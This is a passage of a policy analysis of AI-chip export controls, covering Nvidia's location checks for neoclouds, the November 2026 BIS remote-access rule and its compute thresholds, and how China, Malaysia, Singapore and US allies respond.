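Nvidia's power over a neocloud, a company that rents out GPUs, comes mainly from controlling the supply of new ones. A neocloud needs a steady supply to keep its customers, so losing preferred access could harm it more than a fine. Nvidia can also apply a sales condition in many countries at once without waiting for a legislature, and because Fleet Intelligence is software, the condition can reach chips that customers already have. The reported condition for South-East Asia and the worldwide one came less than a month apart.

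This power depends on the buyer wanting to buy again. A shell company set up for one large purchase has no future orders to lose. Many users also buy Nvidia's chips in complete servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, or from resellers, and each seller would have to pass the condition on to its buyer. Nvidia cannot search a building without permission, seize a GPU or prosecute anyone. The connection to BIS audits makes up for some of this, because giving BIS false information violates the export regulations. An operator that forged its location data for an audit would therefore risk legal penalties as well as its contract with Nvidia.

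The threat to withhold chips also works only if Nvidia is willing to lose the sale, and its financial ties to some neoclouds make that harder. NDTV Profit, citing a Goldman Sachs research note of July 2026, reports that Nvidia has begun to guarantee selected neoclouds a minimum revenue on the GPUs it supplies. Nvidia makes up the shortfall if they cannot rent out the capacity, and in return receives a share of their revenue above a set threshold. Firmus and Sharon AI were among the first to sign. If Nvidia cut off such a customer over suspicious location data, it could lose the chip sales and its share of the rental income, and might have to pay out on the guarantee.

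Nvidia also has reason to be strict, because each new case of diversion strengthens the argument for outright export bans, which would cost it far more than losing one neocloud. If the report about its buyer list is accurate, it has already turned away a good deal of Asian business. But that happened while prosecutors and Congress were watching closely, and Nvidia will have less incentive to investigate large customers if they stop. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if it became less strict, since Nvidia has not committed to publishing how many machines fail a check or what it does about them.

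The neoclouds have a different reason to worry about Nvidia's role. Nvidia runs its own cloud business, DGX Cloud, which it says has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. By default, Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia usage data from the neoclouds' data centres every minute. Nvidia says it will also collect anonymous information about faults across all installations to help predict failures, which is useful to everyone but also improves its own product. A compliance version could work with much less data. An operator can switch off the usage metrics and leave the inventory and attestation running, and Nvidia could tell neoclouds that this is enough to meet the requirement.

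Nvidia's sales condition covers only its own chips. Reports on its announcement mention no similar step by AMD, Google or other chip makers, though they may have taken one. AMD's policy matters most, because it sells GPUs to outside data centres as Nvidia does, and a neocloud that disliked Fleet Intelligence could buy from AMD instead. Google has mostly kept its AI chips in its own data centres and rented out access to them, so it has less need for a tool to find them. The Chip Security Act would apply to AMD's exports as well as Nvidia's, so a rival could no longer attract customers by requiring no checks.

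## The remote-access rule for cloud providers

A location check cannot show whether a chip in a permitted building is rented to a company barred from buying it. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that having servers in a friendly country is no longer enough to comply with US export rules. Under an interim final rule from BIS, chip sellers and data-centre operators must also find out who the customer is. BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026). The rule took effect the same day, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

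### Renting instead of buying

In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence to send advanced chips to any country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It did not say whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies then appeared to be free to rent chips they could not buy, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Smuggling probably accounts for part of those imports, but a company that could rent openly had less reason to smuggle. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions a recent discovery of B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful GPUs, in a data centre used by China Telecom.

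BIS had proposed identity checks for remote customers earlier, in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to verify who their foreign customers were, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who might be training large AI models useful for cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without making the proposal final. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty, but not the order from his first term that had called for the identity checks.

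The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule cover different providers. The 2024 proposal was aimed at American cloud companies, including their data centres in the United States. The 2026 rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and National Law Review points out that a chip in an American data centre has never been exported. The rule's text therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, but it may cover one that rents the same chips in Johor, Malaysia.

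### What needs a licence

Under the rule's main provision, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A seller also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability of this. "Restricted companies" here means companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. BIS will decide applications case by case.

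The duty also falls on the operator after the sale. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. For example, a Malaysian company that bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers would now need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn their buyers about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

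BIS also announced a reading of its 2023 control under which a chip is "for" a restricted company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements:

- A data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to one Chinese company. That is 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold, but the company uses 60 per cent of the total, so the 2023 control applies.
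- A data centre with 100,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same company. This is only 1 per cent of the total, but it comes to 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.
- A data centre with 1,000 H100s rents out 400 in this way. Neither control applies.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

The exact TPP of an H100 is 15,832, so the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

An operator can give restricted companies access to 757 H100s without a licence, but not 758. News reports rounded this to about 750. H100s usually come eight to a server, which makes the practical limit 94 servers. Newer chips score higher, so fewer of them reach the threshold, as National Law Review's estimates show:

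| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack of 72 GPUs | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| GB300 rack of 72 GPUs | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The limit of 12 million TPP is less than half the 26.9 million that the rescinded Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence. It is also small compared with the clusters that train leading models. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of that, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights.

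But 757 H100s are still useful to a capable developer. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At the same speed per chip, 757 H100s could do that training in about five months. The threshold is also based on capacity rather than time, so a customer renting 700 H100s for a year stays below it, while a customer renting 800 for a day exceeds it.

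A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, none of which would need a licence under the new control. BIS limits this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites connected by physical or digital networks so that they can share work and resources. An operator serving a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 more in Jakarta would exceed the threshold if the two sites were linked. BIS would count independent operators separately. Training one model across ten of them would be awkward but not impossible, and running a copy of a finished model on each would be easy.

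Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule's wording also leaves unclear whether an operator must add together the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would be below the threshold individually but above it together. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will probably combine their capacity.

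### Parents, investors and the customer's customer

The test based on headquarters and ultimate parents is older than the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) dates the test to November 2023, when regulations issued the previous month took effect. Some exporters had wondered whether BIS stopped applying the test when it suspended the Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the suspension never covered sales to companies with Chinese parents, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is a restricted company wherever it operates.

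A company with Chinese investors but no Chinese parent is a harder case. Sellers must now find out whether a data centre's customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" from an embargoed country or Macau. BIS says this is meant to stop companies avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the wording may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, and Jones Day describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies owned or controlled from China. The operator's checks would have to cover a Singapore start-up with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder. Whether the start-up counts towards the 12 million TPP depends on how much control that shareholder has and which reading BIS adopts.

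The checks also cover what an unrestricted customer does with the computing power. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule applies to customers that train AI models for a restricted company, help to train them or provide models to one. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.) An Indonesian developer could therefore create a licensing problem for the data centre it uses by selling a Chinese company access to its chatbot. The data centre would have to learn about the sale from the developer, because its own records wouldn't show it.

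Each company in the chain has to collect information from the next. The chip seller must obtain details of the data centre's customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. This gives sellers a strong reason to insist on answers, and data centres to provide them, without BIS having to inspect anyone, but it does not ensure that the answers are true.

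### Operators with existing customers

To continue, an operator that was already giving restricted companies a "significant volume" of computing power must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Applying by that date is not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline because BIS processed its application slowly. The penalty BIS mentions is future export restrictions, which would cut off the operator's supply of chips.

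The rule does not define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold, and adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The comment period ends 29 days before the deadline, so operators cannot expect BIS to answer their questions in a revised rule before they have to decide whether they need a licence.

### Five countries and two exceptions

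Separately, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their intended use. BIS considers diversion unusually likely in these countries and can add others to the list. In each case, it will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS. Holland & Knight lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved companies. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce may also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

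Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports to BIS each month. According to National Law Review, each report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product and its export class, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports would show BIS where American cloud companies send their chips, but not where the chips go after delivery.

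This exemption gives an American company in Johor an advantage over a Malaysian competitor there, much as the Diffusion Rule would have done in Poland. The American company still cannot rent freely to Chinese customers, because the 12 million TPP control has no exception for American operators. The advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the President recently commented on restricting American companies' data centres abroad, but it is unclear whether his comments will lead to a policy.

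The other exception lets an operator provide restricted companies with any amount of computing power that they use only for a "commercial recommender system", if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, for example in an online shop or on social media. It must be designed and used exclusively for that purpose, and it cannot generate new content. The exception allows Chinese internet companies to keep serving their customers, but GPUs that run a recommender system can train a language model later the same day.

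### How sellers and neoclouds responded

Chip sellers went further than the rule required. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that sellers have told neoclouds to exclude Chinese companies altogether if they want to keep buying Nvidia's chips. The sellers were also looking for new buyers for GPUs meant for data centres that would have rented to Chinese customers. Neocloud shares fell under renewed pressure, although investors were also worried about whether the AI boom would last.

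The sellers' caution is understandable. A neocloud with one small Chinese customer may be well within the law, but its supplier would have to collect evidence of this and could face penalties if the evidence was wrong, so refusing the business is cheaper. Nvidia's earlier limit would have let a neocloud with 100,000 H100s rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. The rule lowers that to 757 without a licence, and the sellers' warning lowers it to zero.

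Compliance will take a lot of legal and technical work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to amend their contracts so that customers must disclose who owns them and who their own customers are. Operators also need a way to measure TPP across all their customers and should document how they decide which sites are linked. The costs are largely fixed, so they will be a heavier burden for a neocloud with a few thousand GPUs than for a large American cloud company that already screens its customers.

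For operators that depend on Chinese customers, lost business will probably cost more than the checks. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, 757 H100s in constant use would earn about $13 million a year. A neocloud that had rented 10,000 to Chinese companies would have earned about $175 million a year. It would need a licence to keep over 90 per cent of that revenue, or other customers to replace it. Other customers may be easy to find while computing power is scarce, but they might pay less.

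### Authority for the rule and the bills in Congress

BIS had earlier advised that computing services were outside its regulations, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule in court could argue the same.

BIS replies that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", in a quote The Vanguard USA takes from TechCrunch. The rule is written to support this claim, since it requires a licence for exporting or transferring the chip, not for renting it out, and BIS has long controlled hardware according to its use. The argument is strongest when a seller ships chips to a data centre knowing that it will serve Chinese companies, and weaker when an operator that has owned the chips for two years merely signs a new customer.

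The claim about the 2023 control is more doubtful. BIS says that control has always covered restricted companies that rent more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. But Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a May 2025 policy statement in which BIS treated supplying a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A company could reasonably have concluded that such business was otherwise legal. BIS might reply that the statement concerned separate controls on military uses, but it would have to explain why the statement did not mention the broader prohibition.

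The Remote Access Security Act could settle much of this. The House has passed it, but the Senate had not approved it as of 27 November 2026. According to Kasanmascheff, it would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This power would apply to the access itself, so BIS would no longer need to describe a new rental as a transfer of the chip. It could also allow BIS to regulate rentals from data centres inside the United States. Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill could expose cloud providers and their users to legal action.

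The AI Overwatch Act may restrict remote access first. It began in the House as a bill on chip sales to China that gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences. Eastland reports that the version agreed for the annual defence bill also contains provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres, which Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supports. Congress had not voted on that version as of 4 December 2026, and its wording will determine whether the Act confirms BIS's authority or sets a limit of its own. A limit in the statute would also bind a later administration, which could otherwise easily withdraw the November rule.

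### Checking ownership and workloads

Providers can check ownership without relying on the chip. They can ask for company registrations, shareholder lists and signed declarations, and compare them with payment details and login locations. Banks have done similar work for decades and still miss front companies. A shell company that can deceive a chip distributor can deceive a cloud provider too. However, a cloud customer keeps coming back to use the chips, so the provider, unlike a distributor, can cut off access as soon as it learns the truth.

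The amount of computing power a customer gets is easier to establish. A cloud provider has to know which GPUs it has assigned to each customer to bill them. An honest provider can multiply the number of each type of chip by its TPP and add up the results. But BIS needs to verify the figures of providers that might not be honest. A provider could, for example, record 3,000 GPUs under a Malaysian reseller's name when a Chinese company is using them.

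Attestation would help with only part of this. If every GPU signed a statement of its identity, an auditor could count the provider's GPUs and compare that number with the billing records. This would expose unrecorded chips and give a reliable total for the 50 per cent test, but it would not reveal the customer. A future system could have each chip sign a record of the account using it, so that the provider could not rewrite its rental history before an audit. But if the account belonged to a front company, the record would show only the front company's name.

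The customer's workload is the hardest thing to check. A provider can see how busy the GPUs are, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Large-scale training often keeps many chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, so these signs can help distinguish it from answering users' requests. But a provider cannot tell from them who a model is being trained for, or reliably distinguish a large recommender system from other AI models, because training them involves similar arithmetic. Inspecting the customer's code would reveal more, but customers rent computing on the understanding that their code and data stay private.

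The recommender exception would be a sensible place to try stronger attestation. Nvidia's current service checks the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the program the customer runs. A fuller version could also fingerprint the program, as a TPM does with a computer's start-up code. An assessor could examine the recommender program once, in confidence, and the servers could then prove they were running that program and nothing else. Customers would have a reason to accept this because it would give them access to more than 12 million TPP without a licence. But companies update such programs constantly and every update changes the fingerprint, so the assessor would have to approve new versions quickly enough for the business to keep running.

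## China, Malaysia and Singapore: governments that buy or host the chips

Governments that buy or host American AI chips can refuse a US control, match it with their own rules, or add checks that the US government cannot carry out itself. BIS can write rules for a data centre in Johor, but its staff need Malaysia's consent to inspect it, and BIS cannot make China accept a chip. China has mostly refused US controls, while Malaysia and Singapore have mostly cooperated. Allied governments have objected to depending on American hardware, though none has yet had to accept a chip that the US government could switch off.

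### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting materials (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Nvidia denied that there were any backdoors.

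The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. In its statement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator identified no vulnerability, test or affected machine. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, nonetheless put the burden of proof on Nvidia, asking it for "convincing security proofs", according to Notebookcheck.

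The claim about location was partly right. Researchers have run timed location checks on H100s, which are from the same generation as the H20, and Nvidia announced its own location software that December, though customers have to install it. The claim about shutdown had less support. Researchers had proposed ways to disable chips remotely, but the regulator published no evidence that Nvidia had built one into the H20. Nvidia could not easily prove that it hadn't, because outsiders cannot read the GPU's firmware.

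Under Chinese law a summons is not a penalty. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $75,000. The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review, a procedure China introduced in April 2020. If a product fails, operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, can no longer buy it. Micron, an American memory-chip maker, failed in May 2023, seven weeks after its review began, and some Chinese customers removed its chips from their supply chains. The review lets Beijing exclude a foreign chip on security grounds without first writing a technical standard for it.

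### From purchase guidance to import approval

Beijing turned to informal guidance, and by 12 August 2025 officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, with the strongest warnings about government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said the chip was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025)). In a further directive, Beijing told companies to stop buying the chip. Nvidia halted production, which left it uncertain whether about 700,000 promised chips would be delivered, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

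When Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they would need and for what. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says regulators considered linking import limits to purchases of Chinese accelerators. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes another proposal, which would have required buyers to purchase Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. Neither proposal, as reported, included a security test.

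By July 2026 officials were telling companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* relays a report that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, so that limit would have kept out at least two-thirds of them. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

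Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. This was about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned five days earlier, said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, said China had largely refused deliveries even before then (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

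### Beijing's security and trade arguments

Chinese officials argue that a foreign manufacturer can build a backdoor into a chip and use it later. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned that a remote signal could turn on a device's camera or microphone, or make the device collect data and send it abroad. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential positions use Chinese chips and operating systems. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, defended the summons as consistent with international practice.

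The US government has taken similar precautions. Under the Diffusion Rule, approved data centres would have had to remove certain Chinese network equipment from their supply chains. Senator Cotton's original bill included a study of ways to alter smuggled chips, which also gave the Chinese government some grounds for suspicion.

The trade argument concerns who may regulate a sale outside the United States. After BIS released its remote-access rule in November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He said Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far, interfering in China's normal trade with other countries and holding back its high-tech industries. By this reasoning, even a harmless location check in Malaysia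 would be objectionable if it was meant to enforce American law on a deal between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one.

Beijing has also repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and the two other chip bills as attempts to use trade as a weapon, The Korea Times reports. On 17 November the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted with the remote-access curbs (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). It could do so by restricting exports of critical minerals. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept those minerals flowing to the United States. A shortage of them would affect American companies that have nothing to do with AI chips.

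### Whether tracking drives buyers to Chinese chips

Opponents of tracking predict that it will send customers to Chinese suppliers, and Huawei's growth seems at first to support this prediction. Huawei expects its AI processor revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)). It aims to make roughly 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips this year. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that this is Huawei's own estimate, with no verifiable sales figures.

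Tracking itself can explain little of this growth. American export bans had restricted the supply of Nvidia's best chips since 2022, and a licence requirement stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. When the US government allowed sales again, Chinese government guidance suppressed demand. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed the first report that Nvidia required any customers to run its monitoring tool, and those customers were cloud providers in South-East Asia. By then Huawei was already claiming to outsell Nvidia in China, so Chinese buyers were at most reacting to the fear of tracking.

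Their orders suggest that the fear did not stop them from buying Nvidia chips. CNA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with US rules. At list price, these would cost over $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI-chip revenue for the year, though Nvidia may not be able to deliver them all.

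Unofficial prices also suggest strong demand for Nvidia's chips. By late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which also support attestation and which Washington bans from China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. Scarcity accounts for much of these prices, and companies that fear tracking may stay out of this market. Even so, demand has stayed strong through more than a year of official warnings.

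Beijing's choices also look more like industrial policy than fear of a backdoor. Officials allowed some H200s for training models, where Chinese chips compare worst, but steered companies to domestic processors for running them. A hidden off-switch would be equally dangerous in both uses. National pride may have contributed too. Geopolitechs says Chinese scepticism about the H20 spiked after two members of Trump's cabinet called it an outdated chip that could help curb Huawei's growth. A real fear of espionage more easily explains the stronger warnings about government work, and talk of tracking may well have reinforced those warnings.

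Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. On those estimates, a perfect location check would stop only the smuggling, so it would redirect less than a quarter as much demand to Chinese suppliers as a fully enforced ban on renting. Shares in SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, rose by as much as 9 per cent after BIS released the rule, apparently because investors expected the ban to help Chinese suppliers.

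Huawei has few chips to sell outside China. Tom's Hardware expects the company's output to fall short of Chinese demand, because SMIC works without extreme-ultraviolet machines and discards many more faulty chips than TSMC. Xu admits that an Ascend has less processing power than Nvidia's best chips, and says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports while it cannot meet demand at home. A German or Malaysian company that objected to location checks would struggle to find enough Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's. But SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production capacity fivefold over two years. If it succeeds, buyers could have a real alternative well before controls that require new chips are in wide use.

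### Malaysia's export permits and disclosure plan

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, re-export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, or to move them through the country, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The government acted after pressure from Washington. The rule doesn't apply to chips that stay in Malaysia, so a company in Johor can rent them to a Chinese customer without a permit.

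The case of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed, exposed this limit. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL said it was "completely untrue" that its sites had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. On 12 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought GPUs for its own use in data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

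The next day his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether the company had re-exported any chips. The permit rule does cover re-exports. After BIS put the Megaspeed group on the Entity List, Malaysia went further than its own law required. Its investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies.

Johari also announced on 12 November that data centres would have to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much electricity they use, where they are and who operates them. His reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), was that some companies had rented space in local data centres, brought in GPUs and later sent them abroad. He offered to confirm for American authorities what the government knew.

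The duty will cover only GPUs under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). As of late November 2026, Malaysia's Digital Ministry expected to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, probably too late to help operators that need an American licence by 17 February. The trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that confidentiality agreements bind most operators and that colocation companies, which supply the building and power for other people's servers, may not know who uses the chips.

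Electricity readings can expose a large fraud but not a small one. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, and the GPUs together draw 4.5 megawatts. All 10,000 could be running at 64 per cent of their rated power, or the operator could have smuggled out 2,000 and be running the rest at 80 per cent. If the operator had shipped nearly all of them to China, the meter would show almost nothing. A real reading would also include the power used by processors, networking and cooling, which is one reason Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* considers an accurate count from power alone virtually impossible.

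Johari did not say whether operators would have to declare models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. If Malaysia required both, it could check a random sample of chips against the declared list. It would also have customs records and a legal right of entry, which Nvidia lacks.

Malaysia has its own reasons to collect this information. Data centres will account for 11 per cent of its electricity demand in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, and the government plans to charge operators for capacity they reserve but do not use. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of all investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion, or about $30 billion (The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026)). The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about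 RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each.

Malaysia's cooperation with the US protects American investment and the supply of chips, but risks some of the Chinese money. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect work for Google, Amazon and Microsoft to cushion local builders, while operators with Chinese customers face more uncertainty.

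Malaysia's cooperation has earned it little from Washington so far. Sixteen months after it introduced permits, Malaysia was one of five countries for which BIS imposed a new licence requirement. The threat of American import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion gives Malaysia a strong reason to keep cooperating, though mostly to avoid worse treatment.

### Singapore's investigations

Singapore has relied on criminal investigations, and in 2025 it charged three men with fraud. One advantage of this approach is that prosecutors can pursue someone for lying to a supplier about where servers are going, without having to enforce American export rules as such. The limitation is that police usually start investigating after the chips have moved. As of late November 2026, Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed.

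The Megaspeed case also shows why Singapore's help matters even when the chips are elsewhere. The Business Times found that Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its IT equipment as collateral. If Speedmatrix failed to repay, an Alibaba company could have had a claim on hardware in Malaysia. Company filings and loan documents would reveal this arrangement, but a location check would not. BIS has put Apex, Megaspeed and a third Singapore company on the Entity List.

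Singapore risks losing easy access to chips if the US government sees it as a base for front companies, and it is already one of the five countries under the new licence requirement. But many legitimate multinationals also route purchases through Singapore, and intrusive checks on all of them would make it a less convenient place to do business. Targeted prosecutions avoid most of that inconvenience, though they probably miss more diversion than routine checks would.

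### Allied buyers and the off-switch

Allies worry less about smuggling than about depending on Washington. American control over the F-35's software is partly why some European governments have reconsidered buying the fighter. An AI chip that Washington could switch off would raise the same concern for hospitals, banks and ministries.

Washington already has leverage over these buyers, since it can restrict new chips and could probably restrict some software updates. But a data centre that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones for years, whereas an off-switch could stop those old chips within hours. A government that trusts the current administration would still have to consider how a later one might use that power in a dispute over trade or defence.

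Few US allies could buy their chips elsewhere, because Huawei has little to export and the other leading designers are mostly American. Allies could still resist by refusing to allow the feature in public data centres, funding their own chip designs or lobbying Washington. Four governments were able to oppose key escrow at the OECD in the 1990s without first building a rival product.

The simplest answer is a control that reports on a chip but cannot limit it, such as a timed location check. The check can also be deliberately imprecise. If a server in Frankfurt receives a signed reply within 30 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 4,500 km away. The nearest part of China is over 5,000 km from Frankfurt, so the reply rules out China without revealing which German building holds the chip. Ruling out Moscow would require a reply within about 13 milliseconds. The German government could run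 the server itself and share only the results, if the US government trusted it to report them honestly.

Designs that do limit the chip can reduce the danger in two ways, and each weakens the control:

- **Longer licences.** If an offline licence lasts a year and Washington refuses to renew it, a data centre has six months left on average to negotiate or find other chips. A smuggler would have the same six months.
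- **Shared signing keys.** A chip could accept a licence signed by any two of three issuers, such as the United States, Germany and Japan. Washington could not then shut down a German data centre on its own, because Germany and Japan could renew the licence. They could also renew it for a German company that had broken the rules.

Buyers would need to check that a reporting feature does nothing besides report. An off-switch would be easiest to hide in the GPU's firmware, which Nvidia does not publish. If allied laboratories could inspect the firmware, and attestation confirmed that each chip runs the inspected version, that would address much of this concern.

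## Proposals for rules set jointly by states

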